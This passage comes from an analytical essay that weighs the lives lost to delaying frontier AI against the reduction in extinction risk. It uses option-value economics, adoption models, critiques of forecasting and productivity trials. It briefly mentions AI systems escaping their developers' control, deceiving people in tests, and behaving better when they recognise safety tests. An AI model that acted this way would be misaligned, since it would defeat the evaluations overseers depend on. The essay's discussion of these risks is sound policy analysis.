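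| 90 days | 15.3 million | 150,000 to 1.5 million | 120,000 to 730,000 |
| 126 days | 21.4 million | 210,000 to 2.1 million | 170,000 to 1.0 million |
| 1 year | 62 million | 620,000 to 6.2 million | 490,000 to 2.9 million |

If a cancer cure reached only 20 to 50 percent of patients, a 90-day delay would cause between 24,000 and 360,000 additional deaths. All the discounted figures exclude cures that arrive more than ten years after powerful AI, even though those cures would be delayed too.

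Even after these reductions, as many people could die during the wait as in a war. But a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death during a 90-day delay, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. For the cancer cure, a reduction of 0.009 points would be enough, even at the top of the range.

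Counting deaths, however, understates the harm of delaying an end to aging. With a one-in-ten chance of success, a 90-day delay causes 1.5 million expected deaths, and lowering the risk of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points would offset them. But each person who just missed the treatment would lose about 1,400 years of life, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 176, because the treatment would probably never have come. If we count years of life instead, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.15 points, nearly as much as when the benefit is certain. Someone who takes even a modest chance of ending aging seriously should therefore give more weight to delay than the table suggests.

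Amodei seems to accept a loss of this kind. On the crudest count, Anthropic's six-week training delay leads to 7 million more deaths. The delay would still be right if it lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

Critics who want more caution complain that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes control. He calculates that six 14-day waits would add 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. On the same assumptions, six 90-day waits would add about a year and a half. That delay would lead to up to 92 million deaths, and it would have to reduce risk by a little over one percentage point to offset them. Häggström would rather Anthropic gave up the project.

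Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not. Their result suggests that the wait would delay benefits only a little, but would also add little time for safety work. If it sets researchers back only four months, patients lose about four months of benefits and safety researchers gain about four months. Opponents can't consistently argue both that the wait would kill millions and that it wouldn't change when superintelligence arrives.

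The loss also depends on what pace the slowdown is compared with. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed a letter in favor of pacing. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Patients would lose nothing under that slowdown compared with a forecast that extends today's pace. They would lose something only compared with a future in which AI accelerates without limit.

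### When a delay costs nothing

The table assumes that delaying AI by a day delays the cures by a day. That is true if the steps happen in sequence, for example if eight years of trials begin only after AI finds the drug.

A slower path may lose less of the benefit if another slow process runs in parallel with AI development. Suppose AI can't find a drug without records of how a disease develops in thousands of people, and researchers won't finish collecting them until 2034. Slower AI development wouldn't delay the drug's discovery if the AI were still ready by then.

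| AI is ready in | Cure, if trials can start at once | Cure, if AI also needs data from 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2038 | 2042 |
| 2031 | 2039 | 2042 |
| 2034 | 2042 | 2042 |
| 2035 | 2043 | 2043 |

Under the assumptions in the right-hand column, developers could delay AI by four years without leaving any patient worse off. Each further year of delay would set the benefit back by a full year.

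Amodei's compressed century is the sequential case because it begins only when powerful AI arrives. Cancer research, as Transformer describes it, is closer to the parallel case because scientists have to produce much of the missing data "at the pace of natural aging".

Which case is more realistic depends largely on whether scientists already know what to measure. If they do, they can start now, and the data will accumulate while AI developers wait. If it takes powerful AI to work out which measurements matter, nobody can start until that AI exists, and the steps must happen in sequence. Amodei expects AI to choose and direct experiments, so he has reason to think that delay would lose much of the benefit. Companies already running experiments to build data sets for future AI are betting that people know enough to begin.

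A short delay to AI postpones the cure only if AI is the last step to finish, and nobody can be sure which step that will be. If there is a 40 percent chance that it is AI, a 90-day delay postpones the cure by 36 days on average. At the top of the range for cancer, the expected loss falls from 730,000 lives to about 290,000.

This also means that delaying AI does more harm once other bottlenecks are removed. If better funding completed the data in 2029 instead of 2034, AI would become the last step, and each year of AI delay would push the cure back a full year. Patients would still be much better off, because the cure would come in 2038 instead of 2042. So someone who favors pacing has no reason to want slow medical research, even though faster research weakens the case for pacing.

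### What AI can do without further frontier progress

During a pause, people could still use the models they already had. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China stop frontier research for a couple of years. A Semafor columnist argues that current AI could produce years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, as long as companies kept building data centers.

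That is plausible but untested. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, looked for an estimate of the benefit lost per year of pause and found no great analysis. He suggests imagining that everyone has free access to the best current models. Teams could still adapt them with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train them. They could also improve the software around the models, run them more efficiently and reorganize companies to use them. Nobody seems to have worked out how much slower the economy would grow in that case than if frontier training had continued, after one year, after five, and so on.

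People who promise that AI will cure cancer have different kinds of AI in mind. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) contrasts Hassabis, who means tools like AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs, with Amodei, who relies on models that train better models until one can solve almost anything. A waiting period on AI self-improvement would delay Amodei's version but would hardly affect a specialized program that predicts protein shapes.

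Demsas thinks that catching more cancers early would already be a large part of a cure. Nearly all women whose breast cancer is still localized survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of early detection, because a woman whose doctors find her cancer a year sooner will survive a year longer after diagnosis even if she dies on the same date. In any case, existing software can already read scans well. About a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended cancer screening in 2021, and a stronger model wouldn't get them to a clinic.

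Other gains depend on connecting AI to hospitals. Trey Ideker, a cancer researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he expects AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. He said that linking AI projects to the places that generate the data would help most. He would bet against AI being able by that date to design a new drug in real time for a patient whose tumor resists every available treatment.

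Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) sets out what researchers, funders and policymakers should do next. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry, says in its introduction to an interview with her that she believes AI could revolutionize medicine if people build it the right way, but that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer "falls apart under scrutiny". If she is right, most of the achievable gains come from better data, better institutions and existing tools, so a slower path would lose very little.

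The *Planned Obsolescence* essay points out that in every field of medicine, dozens of useful problems go unstudied because there aren't enough researchers. With AI that could do their whole job, there might be hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands. No existing tool comes close to that, and better hospital records wouldn't make up the difference.

Another reply is that specialized and frontier AI are hard to separate. One commenter on the essay argued that the danger comes from large language models while most of the medical promise comes from other systems, so society could restrain language models without delaying the others. That argument became less convincing once OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models began designing proteins. Specialized systems aren't necessarily safe either. Another commenter warned that a model as good with viral genomes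 as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilization.

The benefits differ in how much they depend on further progress in general AI. Better screening and better use of existing treatments need little or none. New cancer drugs probably need some, and ending aging almost certainly needs a great deal. A slower path would therefore lose the least from the benefits with the best evidence behind them, and the most from ending aging, which has the weakest evidence.

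Suppose existing AI could eventually deliver half of the expected reduction in cancer deaths. Delaying frontier AI would postpone only the other half. At the top of the range, the expected loss of life from a 90-day delay would fall from 290,000 to about 145,000, and a 1 in 55,000 reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay. Both the half and the 40 percent are guesses, and a reader who expects aging to end soon would replace them with much higher numbers.

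### Who would wait

Emma Pierson, the Berkeley professor who said she would wait longer for a cure, explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier because of a mutation she shares with her mother, who developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson wrote that it would be a fabulous time in her life for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but that she hoped GPT-6 would be a disappointment.

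Part of her reason is that she doubts the benefit, because researchers can't generate endless data on cancer or experiment freely on patients. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of the laboratories do. Todd's comparison showed that the experts have a poor record of predicting AI's abilities, but her doubt is mainly about data and trials, which the comparison didn't cover. She also thinks scientists aren't yet taking full advantage of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, for example, won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet revolutionized drug development.

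Pierson (2026) is certain that AI will help, and says she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were their only result. But she objects to the other changes that would come just as fast, and wants society to have more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. Her argument doesn't depend on the extinction risk that Bostrom and Jones include in their models, so even someone who thinks that risk is negligible could accept it.

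Her best example is one where haste held medicine back. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared that someone might use it to make biological weapons. For a time, this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. A company that had better safeguards ready before the release might have given researchers a useful model sooner, even if it finished the model later.

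Pierson's willingness to wait is admirable, but a short delay would probably do her little harm. A 90-day delay would kill her only if she developed cancer and then died of it in the 90 days before the cure arrived. The risk is much higher for a woman whose breast cancer has already spread. If only a third of such patients survive five years and they die at a steady rate, about one in five dies each year. At that rate, about one in 20 of those alive on the cure's original date would die during a 90-day delay, even if the cure were certain to come at the end of it.

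Some people who stood to lose more than Pierson reached the same conclusion. The *Planned Obsolescence* essayist, whose grandparents were in their nineties, thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few extra years, but still wanted to slow down. A reader who had thought about the question while their wife was dying replied that the balance favored caution, even if people like her could not benefit. Both already believed the danger was serious, so their answers are weak evidence of what other families would choose.

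## Does uncertainty about benefits favour waiting or going ahead?

People who wait lose benefits in the meantime, but they may learn something that improves their decision. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

Economists first worked out this reason for waiting by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices that nobody can undo, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to them and to Claude Henry, who also published on it in 1974. The OECD's example is a forest that a farmer could clear to grow crops. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information that no one has found yet. The farmer can clear the forest later but can't restore it, which is a reason to wait that a comparison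 of today's average values leaves out.

The same reasoning applies when people doubt the benefit of going ahead. Suppose that launching a technology does irreversible harm worth 30 on average, and that waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth. If the benefit is certain to be 50, launching now gains 20 and launching next year gains 15, so launching now is better. If the benefit is instead equally likely to be 100 or nothing, the average is still 50, and launching now still gains 20 on average. But if people will know by next year which it is, they can wait and launch only if the benefit is real. Half the time they gain 90 − 30, or 60, and half the time they don't launch and gain nothing, so waiting gains 30 on average.

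The information is worth 15 here, because it spares people a harm of 30 in the half of cases where they would have got nothing for it. The delay costs 5, which leaves a net gain of 10. (Economists have used "option value" for both the 15 and the 10, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related.)

If people learn nothing by waiting, they gain only 15, and launching now is better again. In this example, they should wait only if the chance of getting the answer is more than one in three.

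### Which doubts are worth resolving

The cases in the table differ in what is uncertain, but all have an average benefit of 50 and an average harm of 30. In every case, waiting resolves the uncertainty.

| What people know at the start | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit 50, harm 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Benefit 100 or nothing, harm 30 either way | 20 | 30 |
| Benefit 100 and harm 60, or neither | 20 | 15 |
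| Benefit 50, harm 60 or nothing | 20 | 22.5 |

Doubts about bottlenecks or access are a better reason to wait than doubts about how capable AI will become. Bottlenecks and poor access would reduce AI's benefits but leave the harm in place. Launching a weak system, however, would do no damage, so there is no value in waiting to learn whether AI is powerful.

How long it is worth waiting depends on how likely the benefit is. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, people have 40 years left, and a successful launch may give them 1,400. The next table extends the model by assuming that the launch carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, that this risk doesn't change, and that people could learn for certain whether a successful launch would bring the longer life.

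| Chance of the 1,400-year life | Life expectancy if they launch now | If they learned the answer today | Longest wait worth making for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 576 years | 580 years | 4 months |
| 10% | 141 years | 148 years | 2.8 years |
| 5% | 86 years | 94 years | 6 years |
| 1% | 43 years | 51 years | 53 years |

Learning the answer is worth between 4 and 8 years of life in every row. The rows differ mainly in how much life is lost by waiting, which falls as the longer life becomes less likely. So if an answer is coming, uncertainty about the benefit gives someone who thinks the end of aging very unlikely a strong reason to wait, but gives someone who thinks it about as likely as not hardly any.

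### Learning about harm

The best-known economic model of waiting to learn about AI concerns its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine a new technology that can replace an old one in every sector and improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether it will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back to the old one. The longer no disaster happens, the less likely it is that one ever will. In the model, the best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

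In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and to about 3 percent after 40. If one happened, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

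In the model, a better technology takes longer to spread for two reasons. A disaster's damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement increases it. Faster improvement also makes distant output count for more, so a delay matters less. The 60-year figure depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the 4 percent at which the model discounts the future. With a 6 percent discount rate, the same formula gives about 24 years. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces, faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

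Both economists caution that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. Two of these matter especially here. The model measures only output and damage, so it doesn't count people who die of cancer while a sector waits. It also treats the benefits as known, so it can't show how doubt about them would affect the case for waiting.

A third assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, even if no one uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harm shows up only when people use AI.

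His model covers two periods. As an illustration, suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a year, has a 35 percent chance of also doing damage of 30 a year, and will be available for two years. Using it everywhere in the first year loses 0.5 on average, but people also learn whether it does damage. If they can stop using it when it does, the second year is worth 0.65 × 10, or 6.5, on average. That makes the average gain over both years 6, so they should go ahead even though they expect a loss in the first year.

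If people can't stop using AI once they start, using it everywhere loses 1 over the two years. They should instead start by using it in slightly less than half of the economy, which gains about 1. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing the damage equals the share of the economy using AI, so a partial rollout can reveal the damage while limiting the loss. Laboratory testing that always found the damage in the first year, before anyone used AI, would do better than either plan, gaining 6.5 whether or not people could stop.

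Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it.

### What a pause would teach about the benefits

Economists argued over the same distinction long before AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast. A company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but biologists can study how drilling would affect the environment before anyone drills. Fisher and Hanemann thought most disputes over development depended on environmental questions, so it usually made sense to wait and do research.

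Doubt about AI's benefits looks more like doubt about the oil. If developers stopped making more powerful systems for several years, people would still learn a good deal about bottlenecks. They would see the main results of rentosertib's phase 3 trial, how much hospitals gain from the models they already have, and whether poor countries get the new treatments. The second row of the first table lists these doubts as worth resolving.

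People who wait would learn much less about the largest promised benefit, a treatment for aging. No trial can test a treatment that nobody has found, and if finding one takes a far more powerful AI, a pause would delay both the treatment and the chance to learn whether it works. Research on aging could still change the odds, for example by showing that the damage is easier or harder to repair than scientists thought.

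Some things become clear only after people have used a system for a while. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate who still lacks the experience to do a senior job. He thinks gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but none can have experience of events that haven't happened yet.

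Doubt about the benefits is a weak argument for a pause as short as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. That is far shorter than rentosertib's 52-week trial, and nobody could learn much about economic growth from one quarter's statistics. Safety researchers might learn a lot in 90 days with a new model, so the case for the pause has to rest mostly on what they could find out about the danger.

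### Tests instead of dates

Bostrom's most elaborate model deals with this kind of learning. Once the system exists, nobody knows how dangerous it is. The risk that it would kill everyone could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and Bostrom treats all seven as equally likely. Researchers then make the system safer and test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its risk at the time.

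The average risk has fallen to 40 percent by the time of the first test. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64 percent. Such tests are good at exposing very risky systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

With tests like these, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario where the system exists today and safety progress soon slows to 5 percent a year, people following the rule launch after an average of 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. They never learn the true figure, but they wait longer with a dangerous system because it keeps failing the tests.

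Tests don't always mean a longer wait. Bostrom compares the rule with the best fixed pause for people who have no tests:

| Yearly safety progress after the early gains | Average launch without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second row, people without tests wait a long time because the system might be terrible. With tests, they can launch sooner if it doesn't seem terrible. The overall improvement is small, at most 3.6 percent in any of his eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are few and insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge base their decision on the results. Tests would also be misleading if an AI could recognize them and behave better during them.

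His model has no test of benefits. In a simple one, developers and regulators would write down in advance which results would raise or lower the benefit discount, then gather the evidence before deciding whether to launch.

Phase 2 trials could provide one such test. If the true success rate of AI-discovered drugs is 40 percent, the rate observed in the first ten, researchers would need to test about 190 of them to have a 90 percent chance of showing an improvement on the usual 29 percent. If AI had raised the rate to 60 percent, they would need only about 25. A modest improvement would therefore take many years to confirm, but the case for speed depends on large improvements, which would show up fairly soon.

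For aging, researchers could ask the best existing AI to design treatments that greatly extend the lives of mice, which live only two or three years. Suppose people start with a 5 percent chance that a more powerful AI would end human aging, and that today's AI would pass the mouse test 80 percent of the time if it would and 20 percent of the time if it wouldn't. The 80 and 20 percent figures are invented, and treatments that work in mice often fail in people. A pass would raise the 5 percent to about 17 percent, and a failure would lower it to about 1.3 percent. In the now-or-never model, the risk threshold would rise from 63 percent to 86 percent after a pass, or fall to 31 percent after a failure.

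A failed benefits test wouldn't have to end the project. It would mean that people should insist on a safer system before they launch.

### Deaths during the wait

Someone who opposes waiting can answer that delay is irreversible too, since no later decision can help people who die before the cure arrives. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate change. A country that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may also be irreversible. So the fact that one choice is irreversible doesn't settle which is better. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher thought an irreversible action could still be right if its benefits were large enough.

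The longest waits in the second table already count deaths during the delay, which is why they are so short when the longer life is likely. For the person who dies, a death from cancer is as final as a death in a catastrophe. But if people die during a wait, the survivors can still launch the following year, using what they have learned, whereas nobody can correct a launch that kills everyone. This would be true even if every death counted equally and future generations didn't count at all.

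This reply assumes that people can end the wait when they choose, and Bostrom gives two reasons why they might not. First, people put off unpleasant things, so they might postpone the launch each time its date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Second, even people with consistent preferences might keep delaying if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy. A long wait suits them, and by the time it ends a new group with the same interests may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay, but he worries more about a single international body with wide discretion over timing.

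In the worked example, waiting gains 30 and launching now gains 20. Launching now would be better if the chance of the wait becoming permanent were more than one in three.

### Starting small

If people can learn about the benefits only by using AI, they can start on a small scale. Suppose a pilot project covers a tenth of the economy, brings a tenth of the benefit and does a tenth of the harm. In the worked example, the pilot gains 2 on average. If it reveals whether the benefit is real, extending AI to the other nine-tenths a year later gains another 27. The total of 29 is almost as good as learning whether the benefit is real without using AI.

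A pilot has to be large enough to be informative. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the case for partial development depends on how much people must develop before they learn anything. A trial in a few hospitals could show whether AI helps doctors catch cancer earlier. But Gans warns that small trials can miss effects that appear only when a technology is widely used. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

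Acemoglu and Lensman propose a version of staged deployment they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where AI could do little damage may adopt it freely, while the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date. In their model, some sandbox always does better than leaving the choice to firms, which adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could, for example, let AI read scans and design drugs years before letting it run the power grid.

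A sandbox limits where people use AI, which is little help if the danger comes from one system escaping its developers' control. Suppose the pilot in the example caused the full harm of 30 because a single copy was enough. The plan would then gain only 15.5, less than launching everywhere at once, since people would run the entire risk for a tenth of the first year's benefit. For that danger, the stages have to be levels of capability, with developers increasing a system's power in small steps and pausing to test it after each one.

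Governments can also try to make going ahead easier to reverse. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue against strict rules on AI for now. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that they can regulate well if they need to. They say this preparation must start early because the institutions take years to build, and they expect it to have a negligible effect on innovation.

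Their proposal would weaken the case for waiting if it worked. In the worked example, launching now would be better than waiting if regulators could undo more than two-thirds of the harm after finding that the benefit wasn't real. That may be realistic for a bad hiring program or a flood of fake news. But no agency can undo an extinction, so if a system might cause one, a government would have to use its new powers before the launch, even if that meant delaying it.

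## Are claims about benefits held to the same standard as claims about risks?

Deciding whether to delay AI requires estimating both its benefits and its dangers, and each side accuses the other of accepting weak evidence for one of these estimates. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, makes this charge against people who favor delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports faster development because of its benefits to people alive today, mainly faster medical progress and greater wealth. He thinks these benefits are near enough to predict, while AI's effects over the next billion years are not. He points out that housing experts still disagree about what a policy will do in 20 or 30 years, and that hardly anyone would accept a ruinous war now in exchange for benefits over the next billion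 years.

This is a reasonable reply to people who oppose AI on behalf of trillions of future lives. But if AI kills the eight billion people alive now, the deaths could come in the same few decades as the cures. Barnett accepts this and argues that AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilization, so the loss would fall mainly on the present generation, and we should weigh it against the lives AI could save. The comparison is then between two near-term forecasts, one of deaths and one of lives saved.

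Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die whom AI might have saved. That figure is too high even if AI could prevent every death, since about 620 million people die in ten years at today's rate. A one-point cut in the risk would save 80 million expected lives. If AI's main benefit were a cure for most cancers, with the discount of 0.05 to 0.3 suggested earlier, the ten-year delay would lose 5 to 29 million lives and would be worthwhile. Barnett would be right to reject it if AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending aging and we counted years of life instead of deaths, so his example depends on the most speculative of the benefits.

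Charlie Guthmann made the opposite charge in the comments, telling Barnett that you "can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed". He wrote that medicine is slow even when scientists already have the right idea. His example was Skyrizi, a drug that blocks the signaling molecule IL-23. Geneticists linked IL-23 to Crohn's disease in 2006, but US regulators didn't approve Skyrizi for that disease until 2022.

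Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, agreed with Barnett but raised a difficulty for him. Grilo thinks prediction is limited by how much the world changes rather than by how many years pass. If the world economy grew ten times as fast, he would expect the period we can predict to shrink from a few decades to a few years. The benefits Barnett promises would involve this kind of change, so the faster they came, the harder they would be to predict.

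Barnett also dismisses the worry that AI models are only pretending to share human aims, because he finds almost no support for it beyond "bare logical possibility". By that standard, he should be just as skeptical that aging can be cured, since no treatment has yet stopped aging in anyone. There is some indirect evidence for both possibilities, since researchers have caught models deceiving people in tests and biologists have extended the lives of mice.

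His best argument for treating claims about benefits and risks alike is that any AI able to destroy humanity could also help it enormously. He says it could "just as easily" cure aging. A commenter replied that curing aging is a narrow goal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that destroying humanity would be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. So an AI able to do one could also do the other, but this doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely.

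### Forecasts without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on a probability unless the forecaster can justify it. A car insurer can justify its estimates with past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment.

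AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero. They still disagreed this much after spending months trying to persuade each other.

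Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone who always overstates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record.

The two researchers aimed this objection at forecasts of extinction. The table applies it to the benefits as well.

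| Forecast | Similar past cases | Accepted theory | Can we check forecasters' records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better drugs for several common diseases | Thousands of drug trials | Partial | Yes, within about ten years |
| Economic growth of 2 to 3.5 percent a year | 150 years of statistics | Partial | Yes, every year |
| Cures for most cancers | Cures for a few cancers | None | Slowly |
| Explosive economic growth | None at this speed | Several, which disagree | Only for the earliest dates |
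| An end to aging | None | None | No |
| Extinction through AI | None | None | No |

The forecasts in the first two rows largely survive the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of economic effects can be useful. But the benefits in those rows justify only a small risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's highest risk thresholds rely on an end to aging, and forecasts of that do no better in the table than forecasts of extinction. They are also very hard to check against a track record. If a forecaster put the chance of ending aging at 1 percent when it was really 0.1 percent, the error would be very hard to detect, but in the now-or-never model it would raise the risk threshold from 3 percent to 25 percent.

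Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees with the objection, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. One reason to agree is that a government's decision to let developers go ahead or to stop them implies a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, even if the government refuses to write down a number.

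Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar. They say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader pointed out that they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader liked their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but thought the policies should also work if it were high.

### The optimizer's curse

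Even when estimates are unbiased, the largest of them tends to be too high. Suppose a government is choosing among ten research programs that are each worth 100. Its analysts' estimates are right on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 30. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 146, so the government will usually be disappointed by the program it picks. With a hundred equally good programs, the highest estimate would average about 175. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

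The remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for similar programs:

adjusted estimate = average + (estimate − average) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the programs' true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. If s is 10 and e is 30, an estimate of 150 should come down to 105. If the analysts were much more accurate, with an e of 5, the same estimate should come down only to 140.

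An end to aging and human extinction get attention because they are among the largest benefits and dangers anyone predicts from AI. The estimates for both are also very uncertain, so both need large corrections. But the formula requires an average for similar cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again. The probability of an end to aging should fall sharply if it belongs with all the medical revolutions people have promised, and the probability of extinction through AI should fall just as sharply if it belongs with all the predicted ends of the world.

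Guthmann suggests a less comforting comparison. Someone who learned five million years ago that humans were coming could not have predicted exactly what would happen to chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. If that comparison is right, the estimate of extinction risk should fall much less, or even rise. The optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust the largest claims on both sides, but it doesn't show which side exaggerates more.

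When companies disagree about the risk of launching a system, the most confident one can launch without the others' agreement. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent, and ten companies estimate it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the most confident company will put the risk at about 12 percent and the most worried at about 28. The most worried company may campaign for a ban, but it can't impose one by itself.

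### What kinds of evidence each side has

| Evidence | For benefits | For catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Trials of drugs, cancer screening and programming tools | Experiments on how models behave, but none of a catastrophe |
| Observed events | Mathematical proofs, software and protein designs | Break-ins and deception in 2026, with little damage |
| Extrapolation | Trends in test scores and growth | The same trends in ability, plus assumptions about control |
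| Expert opinion | Economists' forecasts of modest growth | Median forecasts of 0.38 and 3 percent |
| Interested parties | Executives' promises | Executives' and campaigners' warnings |

Overall, the evidence for benefits is better than the evidence for risks, but the best of it concerns modest benefits. The trial that found more breast cancers is hardly evidence that AI will end aging, just as proof that AI helps criminals write scam emails would be poor evidence that it will kill everyone.

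The third row favors neither side. Predicting a cure from test scores requires assuming that laboratories and trials will keep up, while predicting extinction from them requires assuming that safety methods won't. Experts also have a mixed record. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, but Todd's scoring shows that experts underestimated how much AI progressed afterward.

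The last row is the weakest evidence, and it can be used to excuse almost anything. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Eric Schmidt dismissed the harm data centers do to the climate. He argued that people won't coordinate well enough to solve climate change, so powerful AI is the best hope of solving it. The institute says companies that promised technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the fixes would work, but the promise of artificial general intelligence lets them skip this step. It adds that warnings about extinction can also help the industry, because they make AI seem all-powerful.

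### Testing claims about benefits

The best-known test of whether AI helps people work faster is METR's 2025 trial of 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

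METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial were now 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster. Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had grown.

The experiment ran into trouble because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for this reason. Others refused to take part, though this may also have been because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI was most likely to help, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured.

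Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because, for example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week for a project that had little need for one.

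The survey probably still overstates the gains. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see public results from two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

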